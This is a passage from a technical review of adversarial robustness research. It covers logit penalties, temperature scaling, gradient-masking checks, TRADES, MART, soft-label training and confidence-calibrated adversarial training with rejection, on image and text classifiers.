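Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, gave the best argument for thinking that such methods could replace adversarial training. If the logits change in proportion to the pixels, the smallest ℓ∞ change that raises a wrong class j to the level of the correct class y is

ε = ( z(y) − z(j) ) / ‖ ∇z(y) − ∇z(j) ‖₁

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The denominator adds up how strongly each pixel changes that gap. For example, a gap of 4 and a denominator of 0.5 give ε = 8.

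Shafahi and colleagues measured the logit gap and the denominator, and found that adversarial training shrinks both, but the denominator much more. They reasoned that penalising large logits, or large gaps between them, might shrink the gradients in the same way. Such a penalty helps only if it changes the network in some way other than rescaling the logits, because halving every logit also halves every gradient. A gap of 4 and a denominator of 0.5 would become 2 and 0.25, leaving ε at 8. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests on MNIST, networks trained with either penalty but no added noise had 0% accuracy under attack.

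CIFAR-10 accuracy looked much better with strong Gaussian noise. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps, one raising the cross-entropy and the other the margin loss.

| Training | No attack | Cross-entropy attack | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing with noise | 90.7% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | 90.5% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

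The 13-point gap between the two attacks on the label-smoothed network fits the pattern that Schwinn and colleagues later found in underconfident networks. The smoothing was extreme, with target probabilities of 0.145 for the correct class and 0.095 for each of the other nine. A network that matched these targets perfectly would have a confidence of 0.145 on unaltered pictures, so it would fail under a criterion such as "correct-class likelihood below 0.5" even without an attack.

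Shafahi and colleagues then ran stronger attacks on the squeezed network. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%, and 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.9%. They concede that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network against long attacks. Yet they write that extra steps do not "substantially affect accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 11 points. The network's true accuracy under attack is probably lower still, because the 1,000-step attack used cross-entropy, although the margin loss had caused more errors at 20 steps.

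On CIFAR-100, a squeezed network's accuracy fell from 37.1% under a 7-step attack to 26.0% under a 200-step attack. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 20.1% to 16.5%, but this network was a weak baseline because it was trained against an attack of just two steps.

*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) retested several logit penalties with Auto-PGD, using cross-entropy and a targeted DLR loss. The penalised networks were not robust to these attacks without adversarial training, but adding the penalties to adversarial training could improve on adversarial training alone.

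### Changing only the temperature

In all these cases the defence changed the network's weights, so its effect on real robustness was mixed with its effect on the attack. Raina and colleagues separated the two effects by taking a text classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative and dividing its logits by a number far below 1. This raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% without changing the predicted label of any possible review.

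They then ran four standard text attacks. One of them, TextFooler, ranks the words of a review by how much each affects the predicted probability, then replaces the most important ones with similar words until the predicted label changes. The original classifier kept 17.8% accuracy under TextFooler, and the overconfident copy kept 54.4%. Every altered review that fools the original also fools the copy, so the copy's true robustness cannot be higher than the original's. The copy scored higher because TextFooler failed to find altered reviews that would have fooled it.

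An attacker can reverse the effect. Raina and colleagues recalibrated a copy of the overconfident classifier by choosing a new temperature that minimised the cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled reviews. They ran the attack on this copy and gave the altered reviews to the original classifier, whose accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

They had first noticed the problem by accident in Danskin's descent direction (DDi), a form of adversarial training that combines several attacked versions of each input. DDi appeared to make text classifiers about three times as robust as ordinary training did. They removed parts of the method one at a time and traced the effect to gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same length. Normalisation made the classifiers extremely confident, even when they were trained without attacks. In the next table, DeepWordBug is an attack that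 misspells words.

| Classifier | Average confidence | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| The same, low temperature | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| PGD adversarial training | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
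| PGD adversarial training, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| DDi, normalised gradients | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

Adversarial training itself does not cause the illusion, since recalibration has no effect on the PGD-trained classifier without normalised gradients. Adversarial training's real gain is small, at 2 points under TextFooler and 6 under DeepWordBug. A developer who compared only the pre-recalibration results in the first and fifth rows would credit adversarial training with a 40-point gain under TextFooler.

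Raina and colleagues attribute the failure to a noisy search signal. They compared TextFooler's word rankings for each review on the original and overconfident classifiers, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.29. Rounding probably explains the low correlation. With two classes, the probability of the true label always rises and falls with the margin, so in exact arithmetic no temperature could change the order of the words. But once the computer rounds most of the probabilities to 1, many words tie, and the order among them is arbitrary.

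Very low confidence had a weaker effect of the same kind. A high temperature reduced average confidence to 50.00007%, and only about a dozen single-precision numbers lie between 50% and that value. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary recalibration failed here because its temperature search got stuck and left confidence at 50.00%. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature at which an attack on separate reviews found the most errors, and accuracy fell to 22.0%. This method is more reliable but much slower, since each temperature tried requires a full attack.

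The illusion also causes a problem for anyone who uses the confidence scores. On reviews altered by another of the attacks, the original classifier's average confidence was 86.0%, so a rejection threshold could catch some of its errors, but the overconfident copy's average was 99.95%.

### A smaller gain that survived

Raina and colleagues next raised the temperature during training and returned it to 1 afterwards. This is defensive distillation without the soft labels, and it also produces large logits. This time they recalibrated every classifier before attacking it. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on six datasets and, for each dataset, the best training temperature above 1 that they tried.

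| Dataset (task) | Best training temperature | No attack, T = 1 → best | TextFooler, T = 1 → best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 200 | 88.6% → 87.6% | 18.8% → 26.8% |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 10 | 83.7% → 84.2% | 5.4% → 9.2% |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question) | 50 | 93.2% → 93.0% | 20.7% → 23.5% |
| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 10 | 87.5% → 88.2% | 38.8% → 43.9% |
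| Emotion (six emotions in tweets) | 200 | 92.7% → 85.7% | 6.5% → 11.8% |
| AGNews (four news topics) | 1.5 | no clear change | 29.5% → 29.1% |

Choosing the best temperature after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is, and the results varied by several points between training runs. On AGNews, higher temperatures reduced accuracy under TextFooler, which fell to 23.5% at T = 20. When Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of AGNews's 96,000 training articles, a temperature of 10 helped again, raising accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. They cannot yet explain this.

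They suggest that the high temperature forces the network to push the logits of different classes further apart, so an attacker has a larger gap to close. By the argument about halving logits, a larger gap doesn't help if the gradients grow in proportion, and they did not measure whether this happens. As evidence that the gain is real, they report that it persists after recalibration and in a transfer test, in which they used an ordinary classifier to find altered reviews and then tried them on the new one.

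Passing the transfer test is only weak evidence against masking. The new classifier kept 46.9% accuracy on the transferred TextFooler reviews, more than the 26.8% it kept under direct attack. But the DDi classifier kept 52.5% in the same kind of test even though its robustness was an illusion, with only 18.4% accuracy under a recalibrated attack. The case for a real gain therefore depends mainly on recalibration.

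### Checks for gradient masking

Testers can use several checks to find out whether a defence has removed adversarial inputs or only made them harder to find. Each check has exposed a false claim or could have done so, but has also missed a weakness that another check found.

| Check | Weakness it exposed | Weakness it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Another attack objective | Distillation, with a logit-based loss | Distillation, with the original pixel attack run on logits |
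| Rescaled logits | Overconfident text classifiers | Distillation, with the fast gradient sign method |
| More steps | Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet | Adversarial interpolation, even with 400 steps |
| More random starts | Logit squeezing on MNIST | Shafahi's squeezed network, with nine restarts |
| No gradients | Logit squeezing, in part | Most of the errors on the same MNIST network |
| Transferred inputs | Distillation | DDi text classifier |
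| Unlimited budget | None of these cases | Shafahi's squeezed network |

Moving from probabilities to logits is not always enough. The version of the pixel attack that uses logits also failed on distilled networks, because it treats every class as equally important. It skips a pixel that would raise the chosen class's logit by 10 if the same pixel would raise the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted by 15. Large logits make such conflicts worse. Rescaling does not always work either. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

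Gradient-free attacks are better at detecting gradient masking than at measuring it. When Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA on MNIST, the squeezed network kept 54.1% accuracy, compared with 5.0% under PGD with many restarts. But SPSA still lowered that network's accuracy by 16 points more than the standard PGD attack did, while the difference on the adversarially trained networks was 1 to 3 points. An attack that ignores the gradient should not do much better than one that uses it, so a large difference is a reason to keep testing.

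A transfer test exposes more errors in a second network if the tester starts with images that the first network misclassifies confidently. Carlini and Wagner altered images until an ordinary network's logit for a wrong class exceeded every other logit by at least κ, then tried them on a distilled network. At κ = 40, the distilled network misclassified nearly all of them. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough.

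Shafahi and colleagues' network passed two common sanity checks that they ran. An attack that could change the pictures without limit reduced its accuracy to 0%, and plots of the loss around eight pictures looked smooth. The first check shows only that the gradient is of some use to an attacker. The second is weak evidence because it covers two random directions out of 3,072, and attackers don't choose directions at random.

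A plot of accuracy against attack budget can also reveal masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes a ballot classifier on which Auto-PGD did not become steadily more effective as the budget grew. Worst-case accuracy can never rise with the budget, so a rise in measured accuracy means the attack is failing to find the worst-case inputs.

### What a retest can establish

Every error an attack finds is real, so a retest that finds many new ones proves that the tested model's reported robust accuracy was too high. The true accuracy may be lower still, unless the retest already measured zero. A retest is weaker evidence about models the tester did not have. Engstrom and colleagues refuted the claim only for the released model, while the published figures came from unreleased ones. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own logit-squeezing model from the published description. They used a smaller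 network than Shafahi's and allowed perturbations twice as large on CIFAR-10, so their 1.7% robust accuracy is not an estimate for Shafahi's network.

These failures do not prove that every penalty on confidence fails. Researchers choose which defences to retest, and surprising claims attract more attention than modest ones, so the published cases are not a random sample. In both the 2018 and 2020 retests, penalties did better when combined with adversarial training than when used instead of it, and some confidence-regularising defences have withstood strong attacks.

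The retests also kept misclassification as the criterion for a successful attack, though they changed what the attacker searched for and sometimes how long the search ran. None of them measured how far the correct class's likelihood falls while the predicted label stays correct, and a network trained to have a confidence of 0.145 would differ most from Mądry's on that measure.

### Defences published in 2026

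Developers now often run some of these checks themselves. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) presents HICAT, a method that aims for robust networks with high confidence. Its developers attacked it with up to 500 steps, using cross-entropy, a difference of logits and a projection-based loss as objectives. HICAT stayed ahead of the other methods throughout, while two of them, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply as the attack grew longer. This is much better evidence than the 10-step attacks of 2018 provided, although it comes from the method's developers.

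*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports that its defence, ConjMask, strongly resisted attacks on cross-entropy but had almost no accuracy under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The researchers then added a penalty on the logits. On EfficientNet-B0, accuracy under DLR rose from 0.2% to 28.4%, while accuracy under cross-entropy attacks dropped noticeably. On a small vision transformer, accuracy under DLR rose only from 14.0% to 15.9%. The penalty may have made the networks more robust, or it may have obstructed DLR attacks as ConjMask had obstructed cross-entropy attacks. Gradient-free attacks and attacks with many restarts could help determine which, since logit squeezing looked just as good in 2018 until Mosbach and colleagues added restarts.

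*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) deliberately uses the illusion as a defence. It multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number on each query. The predicted label never changes, but the probabilities do, which misleads attackers who see only the network's outputs and use them to guide a search. The defence doesn't remove any adversarial inputs. Attackers who have the weights can leave out the multiplication, and the Boundary Attack needs only the label.

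Even the scores may reveal more than intended, because the logarithm of each probability equals m times the logit minus a constant shared by all classes, and neither m nor the constant affects DLR. If the network has at least three classes and reports all their probabilities precisely enough, an attacker could use them to compute the same DLR value as from the logits on every query.

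## Training experiments that compare the two kinds of defence

Standard adversarial training minimises the worst-case cross-entropy, so it already acts on likelihood. Defences that regularise confidence therefore differ from it only in degree. Most of them still search for adversarial images, but change either the search objective or the output the network should give for those images.

| Training method | The attack in training looks for | Best output on the attacked picture |
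|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | high cross-entropy | probability 1 for the correct class |
| TRADES | an output unlike the original picture's | the same output as on the original picture |
| MART | high cross-entropy | the correct class, plus agreement with the original output where that output is unsure |
| Label smoothing | high cross-entropy | a high probability for the correct class and equal small shares for the rest |
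| Self-distilled soft labels | high cross-entropy | the true label mixed with the output of an averaged copy of the network |
| Uncertainty-targeted training | high entropy | probability 1 for the correct class |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | high confidence in a wrong class | nearly equal probabilities for all classes |

Researchers mostly compare these methods by robust accuracy. If a method gains much more under PGD than under AutoAttack, part of its gain came from obstructing the PGD search.

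### Agreement between outputs: TRADES and MART

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang's group introduced in 2019, minimises a sum of two terms:

L(x, y) + β · [ maximum over allowed δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

L(x, y) is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered picture. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(k) log( p(k)/q(k) ), which is zero when two outputs p and q agree and grows as they differ. The two terms are meant to reduce two kinds of error under attack. The network mislabels some pictures even when they are unaltered, and it labels others correctly but so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. The cross-entropy term reduces the first kind of error, and the divergence term reduces the second by moving the boundary away from the pictures. The weight β, often 6, sets the balance between the terms.

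The divergence term in TRADES doesn't contain the true label, and it favours low confidence. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on a picture and 0.60 on the attacked version. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.11 + 6 × 0.226 = 1.46. Dividing all the logits by 2.6 changes these probabilities to 0.70 and 0.54 and lowers the loss to 0.68, although the predicted labels stay the same. The same division would raise the standard adversarial training loss from 0.51 to 0.62. TRADES can therefore lower confidence on pictures that withstand the attack, whereas standard adversarial training raises it.

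Like adversarial logit pairing, TRADES penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and adversarial inputs, but it has held up much better in retests. In Croce and Hein's tests, its accuracy was only about two percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

MART, from Yisen Wang's group in 2020, gives extra weight to pictures that the network finds hard before any attack. With x′ for the attacked picture, its loss is

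−log p(y | x′) − log( 1 − largest wrong probability at x′ ) + λ · ( 1 − p(y | x) ) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is the standard adversarial loss, and the second penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class. The factor 1 − p(y | x) gives the agreement penalty more weight when the network assigns the correct class a lower likelihood on the clean image. An image with a likelihood of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, while one with a likelihood of 0.40 gets 0.60, twelve times as much.

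The two methods gain little over standard adversarial training when researchers train all three the same way. On CIFAR-10, the gain was less than three points in tests by Liu and colleagues and by Robey and colleagues. Part of MART's gain under short attacks probably comes from masking, since its accuracy fell sharply under longer attacks in the 2026 tests of HICAT.

### Softer labels

The gap between weak and strong attacks is clearer when label smoothing is used inside adversarial training. Ma and colleagues saw a gain from label smoothing under PGD, but it disappeared under their stronger attack.

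One objection to label smoothing is that it treats all wrong classes alike, although a truck looks more like a car than like a frog. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, add that the original label is misleading for an attacked picture, because the attack has moved the picture towards other classes. They expect that a network trained to predict these labels with full confidence will memorise them, which would explain robust overfitting.

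Their method, ADR, takes soft labels from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights during training. The label for a picture is

soft label = w · (averaged copy's output) + (1 − w) · (true label)

The weight w rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the averaged copy improves, and the temperature applied to that copy's output falls, so the labels carry more information about which classes resemble each other. If the averaged copy misclassifies a picture, ADR reduces w by the gap between the probabilities the copy gives to its top class and to the correct class. For example, if w is 0.8 and the copy gives the correct class 0.3, a wrong class 0.5 and another class 0.2, the gap is 0.2, so w drops to 0.6 and the soft label becomes (0.58, 0.30, 0.12). The correct class always has the highest probability in the soft label. ADR uses these labels in the attack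 and in the training loss.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. TinyImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. "Best" is the version that did best under a ten-step PGD attack during training.

| Dataset and training | Best: without → with ADR | Last: without → with ADR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 48.8% → 50.4% | 43.2% → 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.1% → 51.0% | 48.2% → 50.4% |
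| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.0% → 26.9% | 19.7% → 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.7% → 26.4% | 23.8% → 25.2% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 18.1% → 19.5% | 15.9% → 18.8% |
| TinyImageNet, TRADES | 17.4% → 19.2% | 16.4% → 18.9% |

ADR raises accuracy under AutoAttack by one to two points at the best checkpoint and by up to 4.6 points at the last one, while accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images barely changes. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain, because the scores come from AutoAttack. But softer labels may not account for all of it, because averaging a network's weights can improve robustness by itself, and the averaged copy may pass some of that benefit on to the network being trained.

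Wu, Wang and Chen chose soft labels because they had observed that robust networks are less confident than ordinary ones, especially when wrong. That observation alone doesn't show that lower confidence causes robustness. HICAT, published two years later, is designed to produce high confidence instead.

### Training on the most uncertain inputs

Manunza (2021), in *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*, kept the hard labels but used an uncertainty-targeted attack, which searches within the budget for the input on which the network is least certain, measured for instance by entropy. The developer then trains the network on that input with its true label.

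The motivation for training on high-entropy inputs is that PGD often moves an image well past the decision boundary, and training the network to still give that image its original label distorts the boundary. With two classes, an attack that maximises entropy moves an image to the boundary and stops. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, training on PGD inputs produced a badly distorted boundary, while training on high-entropy inputs produced one close to that of ordinary training. The argument is weaker with many classes, because the search for high entropy can then pass through a region with a wrong label. Underconfidence adversarial training avoids this by requiring the label to stay the same.

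On CIFAR-10, Manunza found that networks trained this way had slightly lower accuracy than PGD-trained ones under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, but higher accuracy on unaltered images. PGD training with a smaller budget would produce the same kind of trade-off, so a fairer test would compare networks with equal accuracy on unaltered images. The evidence is also weaker than an AutoAttack score because it relies on PGD.

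Training on entropy had a clearer advantage when the training used one-step attacks, which developers choose to save computation. Training with the fast gradient sign method often ends in catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly becomes very good at resisting the single step but loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD. In one CIFAR-10 run, this happened after about 4,700 training steps. One-step training on entropy did not collapse on CIFAR-10, even with large budgets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, accuracy under PGD fell with both methods, but it fell less with entropy training.

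Uncertainty-targeted training was less stable on a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty. Its accuracy dropped sharply several times before recovering, and PGD training was slightly more robust overall.

### Rejecting low-confidence answers

Adversarial training also makes confidence more useful for catching the errors that remain. If the average worst-case cross-entropy is L, at most L/0.69 of inputs can be misclassified under attack. Wu, Jang and colleagues prove a tighter limit of L / −log(1 − p) for errors with confidence p or higher. For L = 0.5, this limit is 72% of inputs at p = 0.5, 22% at p = 0.9 and 11% at p = 0.99, so a network can make many errors under attack but few with high confidence.

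The test used Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and 1,000 pictures that it labels correctly. For each wrong class, PGD searched for the input that maximised the network's probability for that class, and only the most confident error for each picture counted. The system rejected any answer with confidence below a threshold. The attack budgets are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, where 0.030 is close to the usual 8/255.

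| Attack budget | Errors without rejection | Accepted errors, threshold 0.90 | Accepted errors, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |

Rejection works well against small changes but poorly near the full training budget, where a threshold of 0.90 stops only one error in seven. The lower threshold also rejects 10–13% of the unaltered pictures, and the higher one rejects 23–27%. Rejection does not help an ordinary network, since 98.9% of its pictures still had an accepted error at the smallest budget and the highest threshold.

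Another result in the same paper is too optimistic. With a different attack and a budget of 0.030, Wu, Jang and colleagues found errors with confidence of at least 0.9 on only 26 of 300 pictures, and inferred with 90% certainty that the true share was below 19%. The table contradicts this, because 29.7% of correctly labelled pictures is about 26% of all test pictures. The inference allowed for chance in choosing the 300 pictures but not for errors that the attack missed.

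They also tried to correct answers by moving each input to the nearby point with the most confident output. At a budget of 0.010, this corrected 94 of 352 wrong labels but changed 27 of 8,648 right ones to wrong. They concluded from the failure at 0.030 that a developer should require correct answers only within a small radius, perhaps 0.01, and encourage low confidence beyond it.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

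*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) introduces a method, CCAT, based on a similar idea. Standard adversarial training teaches a network to be confident everywhere within the attack budget but doesn't constrain it beyond that, so attackers can find confident errors just outside the budget. CCAT instead trains the network to become less confident as the attack moves the input away from the original picture, in the hope that confidence stays low further out.

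Half of each training batch consists of unaltered pictures with their ordinary labels. For the other half, the attack looks for the allowed change δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability:

maximum over allowed δ and wrong classes k of p(k) at x + δ

The network then learns a target that mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ(δ) · (true label) + (1 − λ(δ)) · 1/K

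λ(δ) = ( 1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε) )^ρ

With the chosen value of ρ = 10, the target falls steeply. For ten classes it is as follows.

| Size of the change, as a share of the budget | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the network is in use, the system rejects every answer below a confidence threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly labelled unaltered pictures. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6.

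An example with two pictures of different classes, exactly one budget apart, illustrates CCAT's benefit for ordinary accuracy. In standard adversarial training, the attacker can turn each picture into the other, so the network does best by giving both the same output, and it mislabels the rarer one. CCAT can label both correctly because its uniform target for the attacked copies contradicts neither label. CCAT's error on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training on the same half-and-half mixture.

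### Why the method needs rejection

CCAT does very badly when judged by misclassification, the usual criterion. At the edge of the perturbation budget, its training target is 0.10 for every class, so a tiny change in the probabilities is enough to put a wrong class first, perhaps at 0.11. This counts as a full success for the attacker, even though a system with a confidence threshold of 0.6 would discard the answer. To get an error past that threshold, the attacker must raise one wrong class from about 0.1 to above 0.6.

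The next table shows error under the attack that maximises confidence in a wrong class, with a budget of 0.03.

| Dataset and training | Error without rejection | Error with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 95.0% | 63.0% |
| SVHN, standard adversarial | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| SVHN, CCAT | 91.0% | 38.5% |

Rejection reduces CCAT's error by 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 52 on SVHN, but it hardly helps standard adversarial training at such a lenient threshold. On CIFAR-10, however, the reduction only lets CCAT catch up with standard adversarial training.

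In the right-hand column, rejection under attack carries no penalty. If lowering the correct class's likelihood or getting a right answer rejected counts as a successful attack, CCAT fails by design. A network that learned its targets perfectly would give the correct class a probability of only 0.10 at the edge of the perturbation budget, for a cross-entropy of 2.30.

### Larger and unfamiliar changes

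The main claim for CCAT was about attacks that differ from those used in training. Stutz and colleagues used seven kinds of attack with up to 50 restarts and counted a picture as an error if any attack got a wrong label accepted. All networks in the table were trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03.

| Attack not used in training | SVHN, standard | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
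|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1 norm (sum of all changes) up to 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

These attacks go well beyond the training budget. A change of 0.03 to every pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of only 1.66. CCAT also rejected all the random-noise images that an attacker optimised for high confidence, while standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks accepted more than 70% of them.

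An attacker can choose whichever kind of change works best on a picture. Stutz's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022), reports the error when a picture counts as a failure if any unfamiliar attack succeeds on it, including ℓ∞ changes of 0.06. By this measure, CCAT's error was 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 99% on both for standard adversarial training.

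### Stronger attacks on CCAT

A network whose error keeps rising as more effort goes into the attack probably has errors that nobody has found yet, and the original experiments already showed this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the confidence-maximising attack caused accepted errors on 14.8% of pictures after 40 steps, 16.2% after 200 and 40.2% after 1,000. Combining all attacks and restarts raised the figure to 68.4%. With standard adversarial training, the figure stayed at about 61% from 40 steps onwards. The confidence-maximising attack also depended on backtracking, which keeps a step only if it improves the objective and otherwise shortens the next one. Without backtracking, the figure reached only 7.2%.

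Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, compared CCAT, TRADES and standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that reject at most 5% of correctly classified images. Under a 100-step PGD attack, accuracy among the accepted answers was 51.7% for CCAT, 57.6% for TRADES and 57.3% for standard adversarial training. An attack that aims at each wrong class in turn reduced accuracy to 34.2% for CCAT but only to 53.7% for TRADES, although it did not take the reject option into account.

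AutoAttack is a poor test of systems that can reject inputs. One network in the same paper had 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack without rejection and 84.3% with it, but only 56.2% with rejection under the attack on each wrong class. AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success, even a low-confidence one that a threshold easily catches, and it returns the unaltered image whenever it fails.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues designed attacks for each defence's rejection rule. The table compares their results with the original ones. Each figure is the error under attack with free rejection, and "standard" means standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the original tests used budgets of 0.03 and 0.06, while the later ones used slightly larger budgets of 8/255 and 16/255.

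| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | CCAT, original → later | Standard, original → later |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (training budget) | 7.4% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 8.4% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 11.9% → 24.5% | 100% → 100% |
| SVHN, about 0.03 (training budget) | 39.1% → 54.7% | 56.0% → 53.9% |
| SVHN, about 0.06 | 53.1% → 94.5% | 88.4% → 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, about 0.03 (training budget) | 68.4% → 72.3% | 62.7% → 50.0% |
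| CIFAR-10, about 0.06 | 92.4% → 91.2% | 93.7% → 89.5% |

CCAT lost its advantage on SVHN and did worse than standard training on CIFAR-10 at both budgets. On MNIST, it kept its advantage at the larger budget. The comparison is not exact because Chen and colleagues trained their own networks and allowed more rejections on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They also did not retest the ℓ2, ℓ1 and few-pixel attacks, where CCAT's original lead was greatest.

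In the thesis, Stutz responds to two other attacks on the CIFAR-10 network. One automatically searches for a suitable combination of attacks and reached an error of 73.1% at a budget of 8/255. Stutz reran a version of it at exactly 0.03 and got 65.6%, below the 68.4% in the original tests. A wider network had an error of 54.5%. The other attack uses a better form of backtracking. Together with the two older PGD attacks, each with 100 restarts of 1,000 steps, it raised the error to 92.5%.

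Stutz accepts that the network is much less robust under this extreme test, but argues that the attacks took between 650 and 2,077 minutes and that needing that much computing time may be protection enough in many applications. This argument is weak because, if the test covered 1,000 pictures, as Stutz's own tests did, the slowest attack needed about two minutes per picture, and a real attacker may need only one picture. On CIFAR-10, at the budget used in training, most of CCAT's apparent robustness came from the difficulty of finding adversarial examples.

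### Better signals for rejection

CCAT has difficulty partly because confidence is an imperfect guide to error. When an answer is wrong, its confidence can still be high, but the likelihood of the correct class cannot. Pang and colleagues measured how well a system could do if it rejected answers by that likelihood instead, which it could compute only if it already knew the correct answer. On an adversarially trained network under ten-step PGD, accuracy among accepted answers was 53.6% without rejection, 57.2% with rejection by confidence and 88.8% with rejection by likelihood.

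They therefore gave the network a second output, trained to estimate the likelihood from the same internal features. This output multiplies the confidence by a learned factor between 0 and 1. Under 100-step PGD, it raised accuracy from 57.3% to 58.2% with standard adversarial training, from 57.6% to 58.5% with TRADES and from 51.7% to 53.9% with CCAT. These gains are small compared with the 31 points that perfect knowledge of the likelihood would add, presumably because estimating the likelihood of the correct class is nearly as hard as identifying the class.

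Chen and colleagues also object to the scoring. If a system can reject attacked inputs without penalty, it can score well by rejecting almost anything unusual, and a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to take over. They propose penalising rejection more heavily the less the attacker changed the input. One of their attacks searches within a small radius of the input for the point where confidence is lowest, whether or not the label there is wrong.

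If rejecting an image changed by up to 5% of the budget counts as an error, CCAT's error rises to 92.6% on MNIST and 100% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training with a threshold stays within about 0.1 points of its earlier figures. CCAT's error rises because its targets fall to 0.64 at 5% of the budget, close to a typical threshold. This penalty is a little artificial on CIFAR-10, where 5% of the budget is less than half of one grey level, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The problem is real on MNIST, where 99.3% of test pictures could be rejected after a change of at most 0.02, or about five grey levels.

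Their alternative, CPR, runs a short PGD search around each input and rejects the input if the predicted label changes, which suggests that a decision boundary is near. Because CPR doesn't use confidence, the two rejection rules can be compared directly on the same kind of adversarially trained network. Each rule is set to reject about 5% of correctly labelled unaltered pictures on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST. The table shows error at the training budget, again without counting rejections under attack as errors.

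| Dataset and training | Reject by confidence | Reject if the label changes nearby |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard adversarial | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| SVHN, standard adversarial | 53.9% | 44.2% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.1% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.0% | 42.9% |

The label-based rule, CPR, did better in every row, and its results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 hardly change when rejecting slightly perturbed inputs counts as an error. But CPR includes a gradient search, which makes it harder to attack with gradients. Chen and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and combined several attacks, some of which look for inputs that keep the wrong label throughout the search. CCAT's developers had also attacked their own method carefully, but its error on CIFAR-10 still rose by 24 points when someone else used more restarts.

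## How likely the model finds an attacked input

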